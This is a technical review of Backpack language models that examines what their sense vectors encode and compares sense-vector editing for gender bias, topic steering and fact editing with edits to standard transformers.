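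Hewitt and colleagues say that the vectors encode "predictive utility" rather than word senses, and that they kept the name because the vectors still divide a word's possible uses into components. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026), which uses Backpacks to adapt models to new languages, goes further and warns that the senses are not discrete, interpretable categories. The word lists strongly support Hewitt and colleagues' description. The warning seems right in general, although some sense indices are much easier to interpret than it suggests.

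### Tests of word similarity

Word lists are open to interpretation, so Hewitt and colleagues also compared the sense vectors with human judgements. They used four sets of word pairs that people had rated, each with the number of pairs in its name. SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500 (verbs only) measure similarity. RG-65 and WordSim-353 measure relatedness, a looser notion under which "car" and "road" would score highly even though they are not similar.

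For a single index, the model's similarity score for words $x$ and $x'$ is the cosine of the angle between their sense vectors:

$$\mathrm{Sim}_\ell(x,x') = \frac{C(x)_\ell \cdot C(x')_\ell}{\lVert C(x)_\ell\rVert\,\lVert C(x')_\ell\rVert}$$

They also tried a stricter measure, which counts two words as similar only if they are similar under every index:

$$\mathrm{Sim}_{\min}(x,x') = \min_{\ell}\ \mathrm{Sim}_\ell(x,x')$$

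The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and the human ratings, which depends only on how the two rank the pairs. The rows for GPT-J-6B, a standard transformer with 6 billion parameters, and for the 124M transformer use each model's embeddings. Hewitt and colleagues trained the 124M transformer on the same data as the Backpack.

| Vectors | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WordSim-353 |
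|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.442 | 0.367 | 0.679 | 0.684 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
| 124M transformer | 0.478 | 0.363 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| Backpack, sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack, sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
| Backpack, minimum | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.653 | 0.607 |

Sense 12 beats GPT-J-6B on three of the four sets, although GPT-J has about 35 times as many parameters as the Backpack. But model size seems to matter little on these tests, because GPT-J's embeddings do hardly any better than those of the 124M transformer, except on RG-65.

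The same-data transformer is the fairer comparison because it differs from the Backpack in architecture but not in training text. Sense 12 outscores it by 0.04 on SimLex-999, 0.11 on SimVerb-3500, 0.12 on RG-65 and 0.07 on WordSim-353. The RG-65 margin is the least reliable, since a correlation over 65 pairs has a standard error of very roughly 0.06. On SimVerb-3500 the standard error is between 0.01 and 0.02, so the margin there is well beyond chance.

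The Backpack still has an advantage from selection, because it has 16 single-sense measures and the minimum, while the transformer has one vector per word, and the best of 17 measures will tend to score well. Hewitt and colleagues don't describe using separate data to choose the sense. But sense 12 alone wins on all four sets, and picking the best measure for each set would add at most another 0.03.

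Skianis and colleagues provide a better check on the effect of choosing the best sense. They trained a Backpack of the original kind, and its best sense scored 0.70 on WordSim-353. Averaging the cosine over all 16 senses, which involves no selection, gave 0.67, while the model's own input embeddings gave 0.45. Selection therefore accounts for very little of the gap between the best sense and the embeddings. On SimLex-999 that gap was much smaller, with 0.42 for the best sense and 0.37 for the embeddings. The Backpack's embeddings may be worse than a transformer's, so these results don't show how large the advantage over a transformer is.

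More than one sense index tracked relatedness in the same experiment. Six of the 16 senses had correlations above 0.6 on WordSim-353. In a model with 64 senses per word, only eight did, which suggests that most of the additional vectors do something else.

The Backpack measures also have different strengths. Sense 14 is the best at verb similarity but worse than the transformer on both relatedness sets. That makes sense if it encodes the objects of verbs, since verbs that take the same objects often have similar meanings. The "objects of verbs" label came from a few word lists, so this result is independent support for it. The minimum does best on SimLex-999 and poorly on WordSim-353, as one would expect if related words, unlike similar ones, can differ in many respects.

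Skianis and colleagues also ran their tests on the released Backpack and found the same pattern, with the minimum strongest on SimLex-999 and a single sense strongest on RG-65 and WordSim-353. Their values were 0.02 to 0.07 higher than the published ones, which they attribute to differences in which words their test covered and to choosing the best sense separately for each set. The choice of sense can't explain the whole increase, because the minimum, which doesn't involve choosing a sense, also rose from 0.540 to 0.568 on SimLex-999. Their test confirms the measurement on the same trained weights, but it doesn't show whether another training run would produce similar senses.

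These tests are good evidence that sense vectors contain lexical information in a more accessible form than a transformer's embeddings do. They don't show that the transformer lacks the information, since its layers might extract something similar from the embedding. They also don't test ambiguity, because the raters judged each pair without sentence context.

### When tokens are characters

Many English tokens are whole words, but Hewitt and colleagues note that short fragments in English are hard to interpret. It was unclear whether sense vectors would be readable in a language where most words consist of several tokens. Sun and Hewitt tested this with Chinese, using one token per character. They trained their larger Backpack, which had 134 million parameters and 16 senses per character, on Wikipedia entries, news articles, and questions with answers. Its perplexity was 9.18, slightly worse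 than the 8.87 of a standard transformer with 104 million parameters.

Sense indices again had recognizable roles. Sense 10, like index 3 in the English model, favours characters that complete a word. For the character meaning "enter" or "advance", it favours the second characters of the words for "attack", "march" and "make progress". Sense 12 favours related characters, such as "early" and "night" for the character meaning "sky" or "day". Its role is less clear for "enter", where its top five include "blanket" and "eddy". Gender was harder to locate. Reducing sense 3 lowered gender bias for "police" but not for other professions, and Sun and Hewitt suspect that the model spreads information about gender over several senses.

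A word of several characters has no sense vectors of its own, so the model has to build its meaning from its characters' sense vectors. Sun and Hewitt suspected that it combines them in proportions that stay the same across contexts. For 120 compound words, 102 loanwords (whose characters only indicate the sound) and 104 idioms, they measured how the weight on each sense number was divided among the word's characters, and how much the division changed between seven short prompts, such as "The meaning of WORD is". The shares stayed within 10% of their average in 70% of cases for compounds, 61% for loanwords and 85% for idioms. They moved by more than 20% in only 4%, 10% and 1% of cases, respectively.

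If the shares are stable, one can treat the word $w$ as having derived sense vectors

$$C(w)_\ell \approx \sum_{s} \lambda_{\ell s}\, C(x_s)_\ell$$

where $x_s$ are its characters and $\lambda_{\ell s}$ is the usual share of character $s$ for sense number $\ell$. A fixed set of vectors can therefore exist for a unit that the tokenizer doesn't recognize. The prompts were short and few, though, and a word might behave less regularly in long texts. Stable weights also don't make the result readable. Idioms had the most stable weights, but the prediction that Sun and Hewitt couldn't trace to any particular sense vector was the end of an idiom.

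Averaging the vectors of a word's characters gives a vector for the whole word, which can be tested on two Chinese sets of rated word pairs, WordSim-240 and WordSim-297. Sense 9 had correlations of 0.384 and 0.426 with the ratings, compared with 0.225 and 0.334 for the embeddings of a transformer of similar size. Word2vec vectors trained directly on whole words reached 0.561 and 0.626. The Backpack's advantage over the transformer therefore also holds for Chinese characters, a very different kind of token, but character senses, at least when simply averaged, match the ratings much less well than word vectors do.

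### Why the vectors specialize

The drop in perplexity with more senses per word gives a reason for a word's sense vectors to differ from each other. It doesn't explain why people can recognize what the differences mean, or why the vector at index 3 should do similar things for "pizza" and "interest". Hewitt and colleagues offer two possible and compatible explanations. All words share a feed-forward network, and the contextualization network may learn to give similar patterns of weights to senses with similar roles.

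A calculation in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* helps to show how the weights could have this effect. For a sense vector $c$, the direction that reduces the prediction loss fastest is

$$\sum_t \alpha_{tc}\,\big(e_{y_t} - \bar e_t\big)$$

where $\alpha_{tc}$ is the weight on $c$ when the model predicts the word $y_t$, $e_{y_t}$ is that word's column of the output matrix, and $\bar e_t$ is the average column under the model's current prediction. Training thus moves a sense vector towards the words that actually occur where it has weight, and more strongly the higher the weight. Each index has its own query and key matrices, which all words share. If those of index 3 put most of their weight on the latest word, sense 3 of every word will move towards whatever tends to come next. An index that spreads its weight over earlier words will instead pick up words on the same topic.

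This explanation is plausible but remains a conjecture. The calculation treats each sense vector as independent, but in the original training, changing a vector of "bank" means changing the shared network, which affects other words too. No experiment has distinguished between the two explanations. One could train a small Backpack with a separate table of sense vectors in place of the shared network. If the roles still matched across words, the shared query and key matrices would be the likely cause.

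Either way, the consistent numbering probably comes from the parts of the model that words share. In a standard transformer, an attention head's OV map also applies one fixed transformation to every token, so a head would be the natural counterpart of a sense index.

### Whether the same senses recur

It is also unclear how much the particular roles depend on chance. Training starts from random weights, so another random seed might produce a different set of relations. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that findings about a model's components should show some robustness across models that differ only in the seed if they are to generalize at all. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tests for this robustness in attention heads that may help disambiguate words, using nine seeds of Pythia-14M, a small standard transformer.

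No published study appears to have done the same for sense vectors. The senses Hewitt and colleagues describe all come from one trained model. Skianis and colleagues trained some of their Backpacks with three seeds, but compared the models' perplexities, not the content of their senses. Sun and Hewitt's two Chinese Backpacks differ in size and training settings, so they are not a proper test either. The sense they report for the similarity tests is number 14 in the smaller model and number 9 in the larger.

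If a role appeared at a different index in a second model, that difference alone would not matter, because nothing in the training objective ties a role to a particular index. A comparison of two models would have to match their indices by content, for example by finding which index of the second model gives scores most similar to those of index 3 of the first over many words. One could then check whether "science" divides in the same way in both models.

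## Editing sense vectors, compared with editing a standard transformer

A Backpack's logits are a sum, so one can use simple arithmetic to calculate how editing a sense vector changes them. But it takes an experiment to find out whether changing a few vectors will change a whole behaviour, such as choosing "she" after "nurse", and what else will change with it. Researchers have run several such experiments. For some, they also tried edits to a standard transformer, and those edits mostly worked less well. That could mean the transformer has no components like sense vectors, or only that the researchers edited it in the wrong place.

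### Turning down a gender sense

Hewitt and colleagues' first edit targets sense 10, the one that favours stereotypical pronouns after many professions. For "nurse", it gives "She" a score of +11.6 and "he" a score of −11.4. They multiplied this one vector by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. If the model puts weight $\alpha$ on sense 10 of "nurse", the log-odds of "she" against "he" change by

$$-(1-\delta)\,\alpha\,\big(e_{\text{she}} - e_{\text{he}}\big)\cdot C(\text{nurse})_{10}$$

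If "she" has about the same score as "She", the dot product is 23. Even at a weight of 0.05, removing the vector would then divide the odds of "she" by $e^{1.15}$, or about 3.2. (A negative $\delta$ would turn the vector into evidence for the other pronoun, and Skianis and colleagues later built Backpacks that can do something similar through negative weights.)

To measure the effect, Hewitt and colleagues put 40 profession nouns into 13 prompts, such as "My CEO said that". The nouns came from WinoBias, a collection of sentences for testing gender bias. For each prompt, they divided the probability of the likelier pronoun by that of the other, and then averaged over the set of prompts $P$:

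$$\text{bias ratio} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \max\left(\frac{p(\text{he}\mid x)}{p(\text{she}\mid x)},\ \frac{p(\text{she}\mid x)}{p(\text{he}\mid x)}\right)$$

The lowest possible value is 1, for a model that always assigns the two pronouns equal probability, so it makes sense to express a reduction as a share of the amount above 1.

To edit the standard transformer, *Backpack Language Models* adapts an older method for word vectors. The method subtracts the input embedding of "she" from that of "he" and removes the resulting direction from the embedding of each profession noun. For both models, the paper also tests partial removal, with the fraction chosen separately for each profession using five other prompts.

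| Model | Edit | Bias ratio | Share of excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 7.02 | |
| Transformer | Remove he-minus-she direction | 6.72 | 5% |
| Transformer | Remove a fitted fraction of it | 7.02 | 0% |
| Backpack | None | 4.34 | |
| Backpack | Remove sense 10 | 2.88 | 44% |
| Backpack | Remove a fitted fraction of it | 2.16 | 65% |

One vector per noun therefore accounts for much of the Backpack's bias in these prompts, but about a third of the excess remains even after the best edit. Some of that remainder may come from the noun's other 15 senses. The noun can also change the weights on other words' senses, as the subject does in Chen and Kim's sentences about "the authors". Editing a sense vector cannot prevent this.

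Because the bias measure is an average of ratios, a few extreme prompts can dominate it. For example, three prompts with a ratio of 1.2 and one with a ratio of 20 average 5.9. The reduction in bias might therefore come mainly from a handful of strongly gendered professions. The Backpack was also less biased than the transformer before any edit, and Hewitt and colleagues say they cannot explain why.

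### Why the transformer edit may have failed

A sense vector goes straight into the sum that determines the logits, whereas an input embedding first has to pass through every layer of the transformer. In "My nurse said that", the model predicts the pronoun from the hidden state at "that". Information about "nurse" can reach that position only through attention heads. Their OV maps, like the feed-forward layers, can turn any part of the embedding into a preference for "she". The part of the "nurse" embedding that leads to "she" therefore doesn't have to lie along the he-minus-she direction at all.

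Hewitt and colleagues do not report removing the same direction from the Backpack's own input embeddings, which would have been a better-controlled experiment. If that had failed too, the location of the edit would have been the likely reason for the difference between the models.

Standard transformers do show gender bias. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) compared 22 language models and found that almost all of them overproduce "she" for stereotypically female occupations and favour "he" for stereotypically male ones. Studies have located gender bias in different parts of the network. In a medium-sized GPT-2, *BiasEdit* (2025) traced it mostly to the feed-forward layers of the first few blocks, with a peak at layer 5. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that found the most biased attention heads in the last four layers of GPT-2 and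 the last third of models such as GPT-J and Llama.

The choice of method explains part of the disagreement. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) ranked the attention heads in Llama-7B in two ways. The heads whose output most directly favoured the biased prediction were mostly in layers 15 to 31. When heads were ranked by how much the prediction changed without them, the top ones came from all layers. Both results make sense if early layers retrieve an association and later heads move it to the position where the model uses it. The output of one head in layer 18 already showed gender bias, and later heads strengthened that bias.

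Interventions on hidden states give better evidence that models use such associations. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied texts in which a technician uses "they", a customer uses "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. The model could use the technician's stated pronoun, the most recent pronoun, or the one stereotypically associated with technicians. For each of these hypotheses, the researchers trained a rotation of the hidden state and swapped some of the rotated coordinates between two texts. They counted how often the model's choice changed as the hypothesis predicted.

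In an initial search over layers, the best swap for the stereotype succeeded in 74% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B, 84% in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma-2-9B, all at intermediate layers. After full training on data meant to isolate the stereotype, success rates varied more, from 38% to 95% across six models. The rotation for the stereotype behaved much like the one for the stated pronoun. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the two overlap, so they may have found a general link between an occupation and its pronoun.

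These results make it very unlikely that the 5% reduction reflects a lack of profession-gender associations in standard transformers. They are weaker evidence that standard transformers have sense vectors, because the swapped coordinates belong to hidden states, which vary with the text. None of these studies showed that "nurse" contributes the same fixed vector every time.

### Stronger forms of erasure

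The he-minus-she direction comes from only two words. Newer erasure methods use many vectors $x$ with labels $z$, such as the gender of the person a text describes, and look for a matrix $\mathbf{P}$ that satisfies

$$\mathbf{P}\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0$$

where $\Sigma_{xz}$ is the covariance between the vectors and the labels. As Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, explain, no linear classifier can then predict the label from $\mathbf{P}x$. Many matrices meet this condition, and a method called LEACE chooses the one that changes the vectors least. An older method, INLP, trains a linear classifier, removes the direction it relies on, and repeats this until no classifier succeeds.

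Hewitt and colleagues didn't try either method, but even LEACE might have failed on the input embeddings. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) used it to remove gender from GloVe vectors, older embeddings with one vector per word. A non-linear classifier could still identify gender with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For embeddings of short biographies, the accuracy was 98.6%. A transformer's feed-forward layers are also non-linear, so in principle they could also recover gender from the erased embeddings.

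Another method in the same comparison, FaRM, reduced the classifier's accuracy on the GloVe vectors to 52.7%, but it damaged the rest of their content more than LEACE did. The vectors' correlation with human ratings on WordSim-353 fell from 0.70 to 0.57 with FaRM and to 0.69 with LEACE.

Erasing something is much easier at the end of the network, because only the linear output matrix comes after it. The difference between the logits of "he" and "she" is $(e_{\text{he}} - e_{\text{she}})\cdot h$, where $h$ is the normalized final hidden state. Removing the direction $e_{\text{he}} - e_{\text{she}}$ from $h$ makes this difference zero in every context. A standard transformer with this edit would have a perfect bias ratio of 1, better than the Backpack's 2.16, but it also couldn't prefer "she" to "he" after "My sister said that".

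A low bias ratio alone therefore doesn't show that an edit is good. The Backpack edit has an advantage because it changes only the vectors of profession nouns, not those of "sister". But it may have side effects in texts about nurses, since sense 10 of "nurse" also raises "professional" by 12.2. Hewitt and colleagues didn't measure such effects in their 2023 experiment.

Linear erasure can also be made more selective. Holstege and colleagues add a second condition,

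$$\mathbf{P}\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}$$

which preserves the covariance of the vectors with another label $y$, such as a person's actual gender. They report that this removes stereotypes while keeping related factual information. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) has a similar aim but extends LEACE from hidden states to the linear transformations inside a network, which changes the model's weights. With such methods, the comparison between a Backpack and a standard transformer would probably be much closer, but nobody appears to have run it on Hewitt and colleagues' prompts.

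### Gender in search results

Afzali and colleagues tested sense editing on search results. They replaced the Backpack's output layer with a small network that scores how relevant a passage is to a query, and trained the model on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages. They then multiplied the two most gendered senses of every word by a factor $\lambda$.

The measure of ranking quality was mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first result is always relevant and 0.5 if the first relevant result is always second. Without an edit ($\lambda = 1$), the Backpack scored 0.334. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it scored 0.325, still better than the 0.316 of a GPT-2 ranker of the same size.

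The bias measure comes from *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?* (Rekabsaz and Schedl, 2020). It compares how often female words like "she" and "woman" and male words like "he" and "man" occur in the top results for 1,765 queries that mention no gender. In one version of the measure, the Backpack's bias fell from 0.064 to 0.053 (17%) over the top ten results, and from 0.059 to 0.053 (about 10%) over the top 40. BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, scored 0.062 over the top ten and 0.057 over the top 40.

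(The direction of the bias is unclear. Afzali and colleagues' formula subtracts the male score from the female one, so their positive values would mean that female words are more common. Rekabsaz and Schedl found all their models strongly biased towards male. One of the signs is probably reversed, but this makes no difference to the size of the reduction.)

The effect is modest and hard to attribute to the gendered senses in particular. Halving any two of the 16 senses might have changed the rankings somewhat, and Afzali and colleagues report no comparison with two other senses. They also give no bias score for the GPT-2 ranker, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a Backpack is easier to correct than a standard transformer. The edit is as simple as before, but we can no longer calculate its effect in advance, because their scoring network has two layers with a non-linear function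 and a sense vector no longer adds a known amount to the final score.

Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, studied the same kind of bias in five standard transformers that turn queries and documents into vectors and compare them to score the documents. They changed the gendered words in otherwise identical documents and traced how this affected the scores. The effect started in the input embeddings of those words, and in most of the models a few attention heads in the last two layers carried it to the document's vector.

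They then tried to steer one of the models at each of these points by adding a vector for the difference between male and female documents. At the embeddings, steering in either direction shrank the difference in scores, and they suspect that it may only have added noise. At the late heads, steering favoured female documents in one direction and male documents in the other. Like the he-minus-she experiment, these results suggest that the input embedding is a poor place to control a standard transformer. But the late heads also help to match words in the query with words in the document, so editing them could make the search results worse. Chen and colleagues leave separating the two functions to future work.

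### Steering towards a topic

The next edit changes far more vectors. To make a Backpack write about a topic such as "arts, culture", Hewitt and colleagues scored every sense vector of every word, 804,112 in all, by how strongly it favours the topic's words. They divided this score by the vector's highest score for any word. They then assigned multipliers above 1 to the vectors in the top 5%, the next 15% and the next 20%. At the middle of three strengths, the multipliers were 2.2, 2.2 and 1.5. During generation, each multiplier faded back towards 1 as words that the sense vector favours appeared in the text. A multiplier above 1 raises a sense's total weight, which the contextualization network cannot do because it only moves that weight between words.

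The comparison method was Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), which Dathathri and colleagues introduced in 2019. PPLM computes gradients at every step of generation and uses them to adjust a transformer's internal activations to make the topic's words more likely. Hewitt and colleagues applied it to their 124-million-parameter transformer and generated 500 texts for each of 17 topics at each setting. They used a separate classifier to check whether each text was on topic. They also computed MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1 for how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing.

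| Model and setting | On topic (%) | Topic words as share of text (%) | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no control | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.95 |
| PPLM, step size 0.04 | 23.9 | 2.6 | 0.81 |
| PPLM, step size 0.05 | 30.3 | 5.5 | 0.62 |
| PPLM, step size 0.06 | 37.7 | 12.3 | 0.41 |
| PPLM, step size 0.07 | 40.8 | 18.8 | 0.25 |
| Backpack, no control | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.92 |
| Backpack, strength 1 | 12.1 | 0.2 | 0.91 |
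| Backpack, strength 2 | 24.3 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strength 3 | 35.3 | 3.5 | 0.83 |

At the same success rate, the Backpack's texts resemble human writing much more closely than PPLM's. PPLM seems to succeed partly by repeating the topic's words, which make up 12.3% of its text at a success rate of 37.7%. The Backpack's success rate is nearly as high when those words make up 3.5% of its text. This fits the earlier finding that sense vectors group related words, since strengthening a vector that favours "arts" should also make "museum" or "painter" more likely. PPLM can reach a higher success rate than the Backpack, but only with very poor text. Even at the Backpack's strongest setting, nearly two thirds of its texts are off topic.

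This is good evidence that sense vectors are useful for control. It is weak evidence about what a standard transformer contains, because PPLM doesn't identify components that represent a topic. The experiment also varied only PPLM's step size, so tuning its other settings might have narrowed the gap. The multipliers applied to 40% of all sense vectors, about 320,000, so the result doesn't depend on any particular vector having a clear meaning.

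### Making the MacBook an HP product

Hewitt and colleagues' third edit replaces one association of a word with another. To turn the MacBook into an HP product, they took each sense vector $c$ of "MacBook", removed its component in the direction of "Apple", and added a component in the direction of "HP". With $e_r$ for the embedding of the word to remove and $e_a$ for that of the word to add, the new vector is

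$$\tilde c = c + \frac{c\cdot e_r}{\lVert e_r\rVert^2}\left(\frac{e_a}{\phi} - e_r\right), \qquad \phi = \frac{\lVert e_a\rVert^2}{\lVert e_r\rVert^2}$$

(The published formula divides by the squared length of a sense vector of the removed word instead of $\lVert e_r\rVert^2$. This is probably a misprint, since the removal that the paper describes requires the version above.)

The size of the change depends on $c \cdot e_r$, the sense vector's score for "Apple". If a sense vector of "MacBook" raises the scores of general computing words but has a score of zero for "Apple", the edit leaves it unchanged. The factor $\phi$ corrects for the different lengths of the embeddings of "Apple" and "HP", so that "HP" gains as much as "Apple" loses.

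The replacement is exact only if the embeddings of "Apple" and "HP" are at right angles. Suppose a sense vector scores "Apple" at 5 and "HP" at 1. With embeddings at right angles, the edit changes these scores to 0 and 6. But the names of two computer companies may well have similar embeddings. If the embeddings have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.4, the new scores are 2 for "Apple" and 4 for "HP", so the edit only partly removes the old association.

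The published evidence consists of three generated texts. After the prompt "The MacBook is best known for its form factor, but", the edited model continues with HP and its computing strategy. A second text about the MacBook also mentions HP, and a third places the American football player Tom Brady with the Colts instead of the Patriots. Hewitt and colleagues describe this as a qualitative proof of concept. They don't report how often the edit works or whether it damages other knowledge about MacBooks, and they don't compare the results with those from a standard transformer.

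### Learning from a single example

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, by Hewitt and five coauthors, provides a much more systematic test. The editing method gets one simple sentence for each desired behaviour, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". The edited model must then show that behaviour in more natural text, for example a paragraph that describes Mauritius and leads up to the name of its capital. The edit may increase the model's average prediction loss on general text by at most 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%, depending on the version of the test.

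There are six tasks, each with its own standard of success:

| Task | An edit succeeds if the model |
|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | gives the capital a probability of at least 20% |
| Heads of companies | gives the name at least 5% |
| New or newly important people and things | gives a related name at least 5% |
| Stereotypes about groups | gives the stereotypical word less than 0.1% |
| Pronouns after professions | keeps "he" and "she" within a factor of 1.5 |
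| Agreement of rare verbs | makes the correct form 16 times as likely as the wrong one |

The researchers no longer chose sense vectors by hand. For each example, they ranked every sense vector $c$ by

$$\sum_{t} \alpha_{tc} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\alpha_{tc}\Big]$$

The first term is the weight on $c$ while the model predicts the words of the example's continuation, and the second is its average weight in general text, multiplied by a large constant $\lambda$. Vectors therefore rank highly if they matter for the example but rarely elsewhere. The method, called sense finetuning, then trains only the top five to twelve vectors per example and freezes the rest of the model. It trains these vectors directly instead of adjusting the sense network, which all words share.

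For "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", the method chose sense vectors of "aur", a fragment of "Nauru". Training raised their scores for "Y" and "aren", the two pieces of "Yaren". These vectors have no effect on texts without the token "aur", which explains how sense finetuning can make a fairly strong change while hardly affecting the average loss.

The table shows the average improvement in success rate over the six tasks, in percentage points. Full finetuning trains all of a model's parameters. LoRA adds a small trainable correction to some of the model's matrices. The last three rows are for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and the final row combines it with the edited Backpack.

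| Model and method | Loss limit 0.1% | Loss limit 0.01% | Loss limit 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, full finetuning | 5.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Backpack, LoRA | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Backpack, sense finetuning | 8.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-J, full finetuning | 11.5 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-J, LoRA | 10.8 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J with the Backpack's changes | 8.3 | 5.6 | 4.1 |

Within the Backpack, sense finetuning is clearly the best method, especially under the strict limits. Most of its advantage comes from two tasks, pronouns and verb agreement. Under the strictest limit, the success rate rose by 12.0 points for pronouns and 10.6 for verb agreement, almost four fifths of the total improvement. It rose by only 2.6 points for capitals and 1.6 for heads of companies. Even on pronouns, the edited model succeeded in only about 21% of cases, up from 9%.

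LoRA was at a disadvantage in the Backpack. The researchers applied it to the transformer's feed-forward layers, which in a Backpack seems to mean those of the contextualization network. LoRA could then change the weights on the sense vectors but couldn't add a new fact to the vectors themselves.

The researchers also checked for unwanted effects, for example by testing whether a model that had learned a country's capital could still name that country's other cities where appropriate. Sense finetuning did more damage than the other methods under the two looser limits. Under the loosest, the loss on the texts used in these checks rose by an average of 2.2, mostly because the model became worse at defining the groups in the stereotype task and at using the nouns and verbs of the agreement task. Under the strictest limit, the damage was close to zero.

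The same study contains some of the best evidence against reading too much into the failed he-minus-she edit. The researchers also tested MEMIT, which changes the weights of a standard transformer's feed-forward layers so that the hidden state at a given subject leads to a different prediction. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, under the 0.01% limit, MEMIT raised the success rate on pronouns by 7.3 points when given only the example sentences. When the researchers also specified the subject word, such as "nurse", it raised the rate by 32.2 points. Sense finetuning raised the rate by 11.7 points in the Backpack under the same limit.

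These numbers don't show that MEMIT is the better method, because the Pythia model is about 40 times as large as the Backpack, and sense finetuning didn't get the extra information. They do show that editing the right layers can substantially change a standard transformer's response to a profession noun. But the original association may not have been stored in those layers, since an edit can also override an association from elsewhere. The researchers cite work by Hase and colleagues, who found that the layers where tracing locates a fact are not necessarily the best ones to edit.

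### Correcting GPT-J with a small Backpack

GPT-J has no built-in sense vectors to finetune. The researchers therefore ran it next to two versions of the Backpack, one from before and one from after sense finetuning, and added the difference between the Backpacks' log-probabilities to those of GPT-J:

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(w) = \log p_{\text{GPT-J}}(w) + \beta\,\big(\log p_{\text{after}}(w) - \log p_{\text{before}}(w)\big) + \text{constant}$$

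The constant makes the probabilities sum to one. $\beta$ was set as close to 1 as the loss limit allowed. The second Backpack adds very little computation because sense finetuning leaves the contextualization weights unchanged, so the heavy computation of those weights has to run only once.

This improved GPT-J by 4.1 points under the strictest limit, compared with 1.0 for LoRA on GPT-J itself, but LoRA did better under the looser limits. The comparison also somewhat favours the Backpack, because the researchers tried 25 combinations of training settings per task for it and 10 for GPT-J. They trained GPT-J with 16-bit numbers and the Backpack with 32-bit numbers, and the lower precision might matter when only tiny changes are allowed.

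Improving GPT-J's predictions with an edit to the Backpack's sense vectors doesn't show that GPT-J has anything like sense vectors. The formula uses only the models' output probabilities, so nothing inside GPT-J changes. If sense finetuning halves the Backpack's odds of "she" against "he" after some prompt, then with $\beta = 1$ GPT-J's odds halve too, whatever GPT-J computes internally. Any other program that assigned probabilities to the same vocabulary would get the same correction. The researchers chose GPT-J because it has the same tokenizer as the Backpack, and they took the formula from earlier work that used small finetuned models to imitate the finetuning of large ones. Making GPT-J editable through sense vectors would require a different approach, such as training an added module.

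The correction also matches the Backpack's errors rather than GPT-J's. Suppose the Backpack makes "she" four times as likely as "he" after a prompt, and sense finetuning makes them equal. The correction then divides GPT-J's ratio by four. If that ratio was 10, it falls to 2.5, which is still outside the permitted factor of 1.5. If it was 2, it falls to 0.5, and GPT-J now makes "he" twice as likely as "she". This may be why the pronoun edits helped GPT-J less than the Backpack. Under the strictest limit, they improved GPT-J's score by 4.7 points and the Backpack's by 12.0. Under the loosest limit, full finetuning of GPT-J improved its pronoun score by 22.1 points, while the Backpack's correction improved it by only 6.1.

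## What changes when the Backpack's constraints are changed

Skianis and colleagues trained a series of Backpacks that differ mainly in the rule for setting the weights on the sense vectors. They kept the text, tokenizer and number of training steps the same. This is a more controlled comparison than the editing experiments, which compared a Backpack with a standard transformer. Those two models differ in too many ways to show which part of the design shapes the sense vectors. If sense vectors simply reflect how English uses its words, changing the rule should make little difference to them.

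The main models have about 70 million parameters and 16 sense vectors per token. They were trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for 20,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens.

### Subtracting one set of weights from another

The original Backpack's softmax weights can't count a sense as evidence against a word. The new rule computes two sets of softmax weights, each with its own query and key matrices, and subtracts one from the other:

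$$A^{\ell} = A_1^{\ell} - \lambda_\ell\, A_2^{\ell}$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $A^\ell$ is the weight on sense $\ell$ of the word at position $j$ when the model predicts from position $i$. The model learns one $\lambda_\ell$ for each sense number $\ell$. When $\lambda_\ell = 0.5$, each weight lies between −0.5 and 1, and the weights sum to 0.5. Skianis and colleagues call the result a differential Backpack.

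The rule comes from *Differential Transformer* (2024), which uses it inside the attention heads of an otherwise standard transformer. Both sets of attention weights there put some weight on irrelevant words, and subtracting one set from the other cancels it, much as noise-cancelling headphones cancel background sound.

The logit of a word $w$ is still the sum of $\alpha_{\ell ij}\,(e_w \cdot C(x_j)_\ell)$ over all sense vectors in the text. This formula also holds when $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ is negative, so the contribution of each sense vector remains exact. *Differential Transformer* normalizes the output of each head after the subtraction, but Skianis and colleagues omit this step at the sense layer to keep the output linear.

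The new rule loses Hewitt and colleagues' guarantee that an edit to a sense vector pushes the logits in the same direction in every context. With signed weights, strengthening a vector of "nurse" that favours "she" could raise the logit of "she" in one text and lower it in another. In the trained model, 45% of the total weight (ignoring signs) is negative, and every sense number has negative weights in some contexts and positive ones in others.

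### Reaching past the sense vectors

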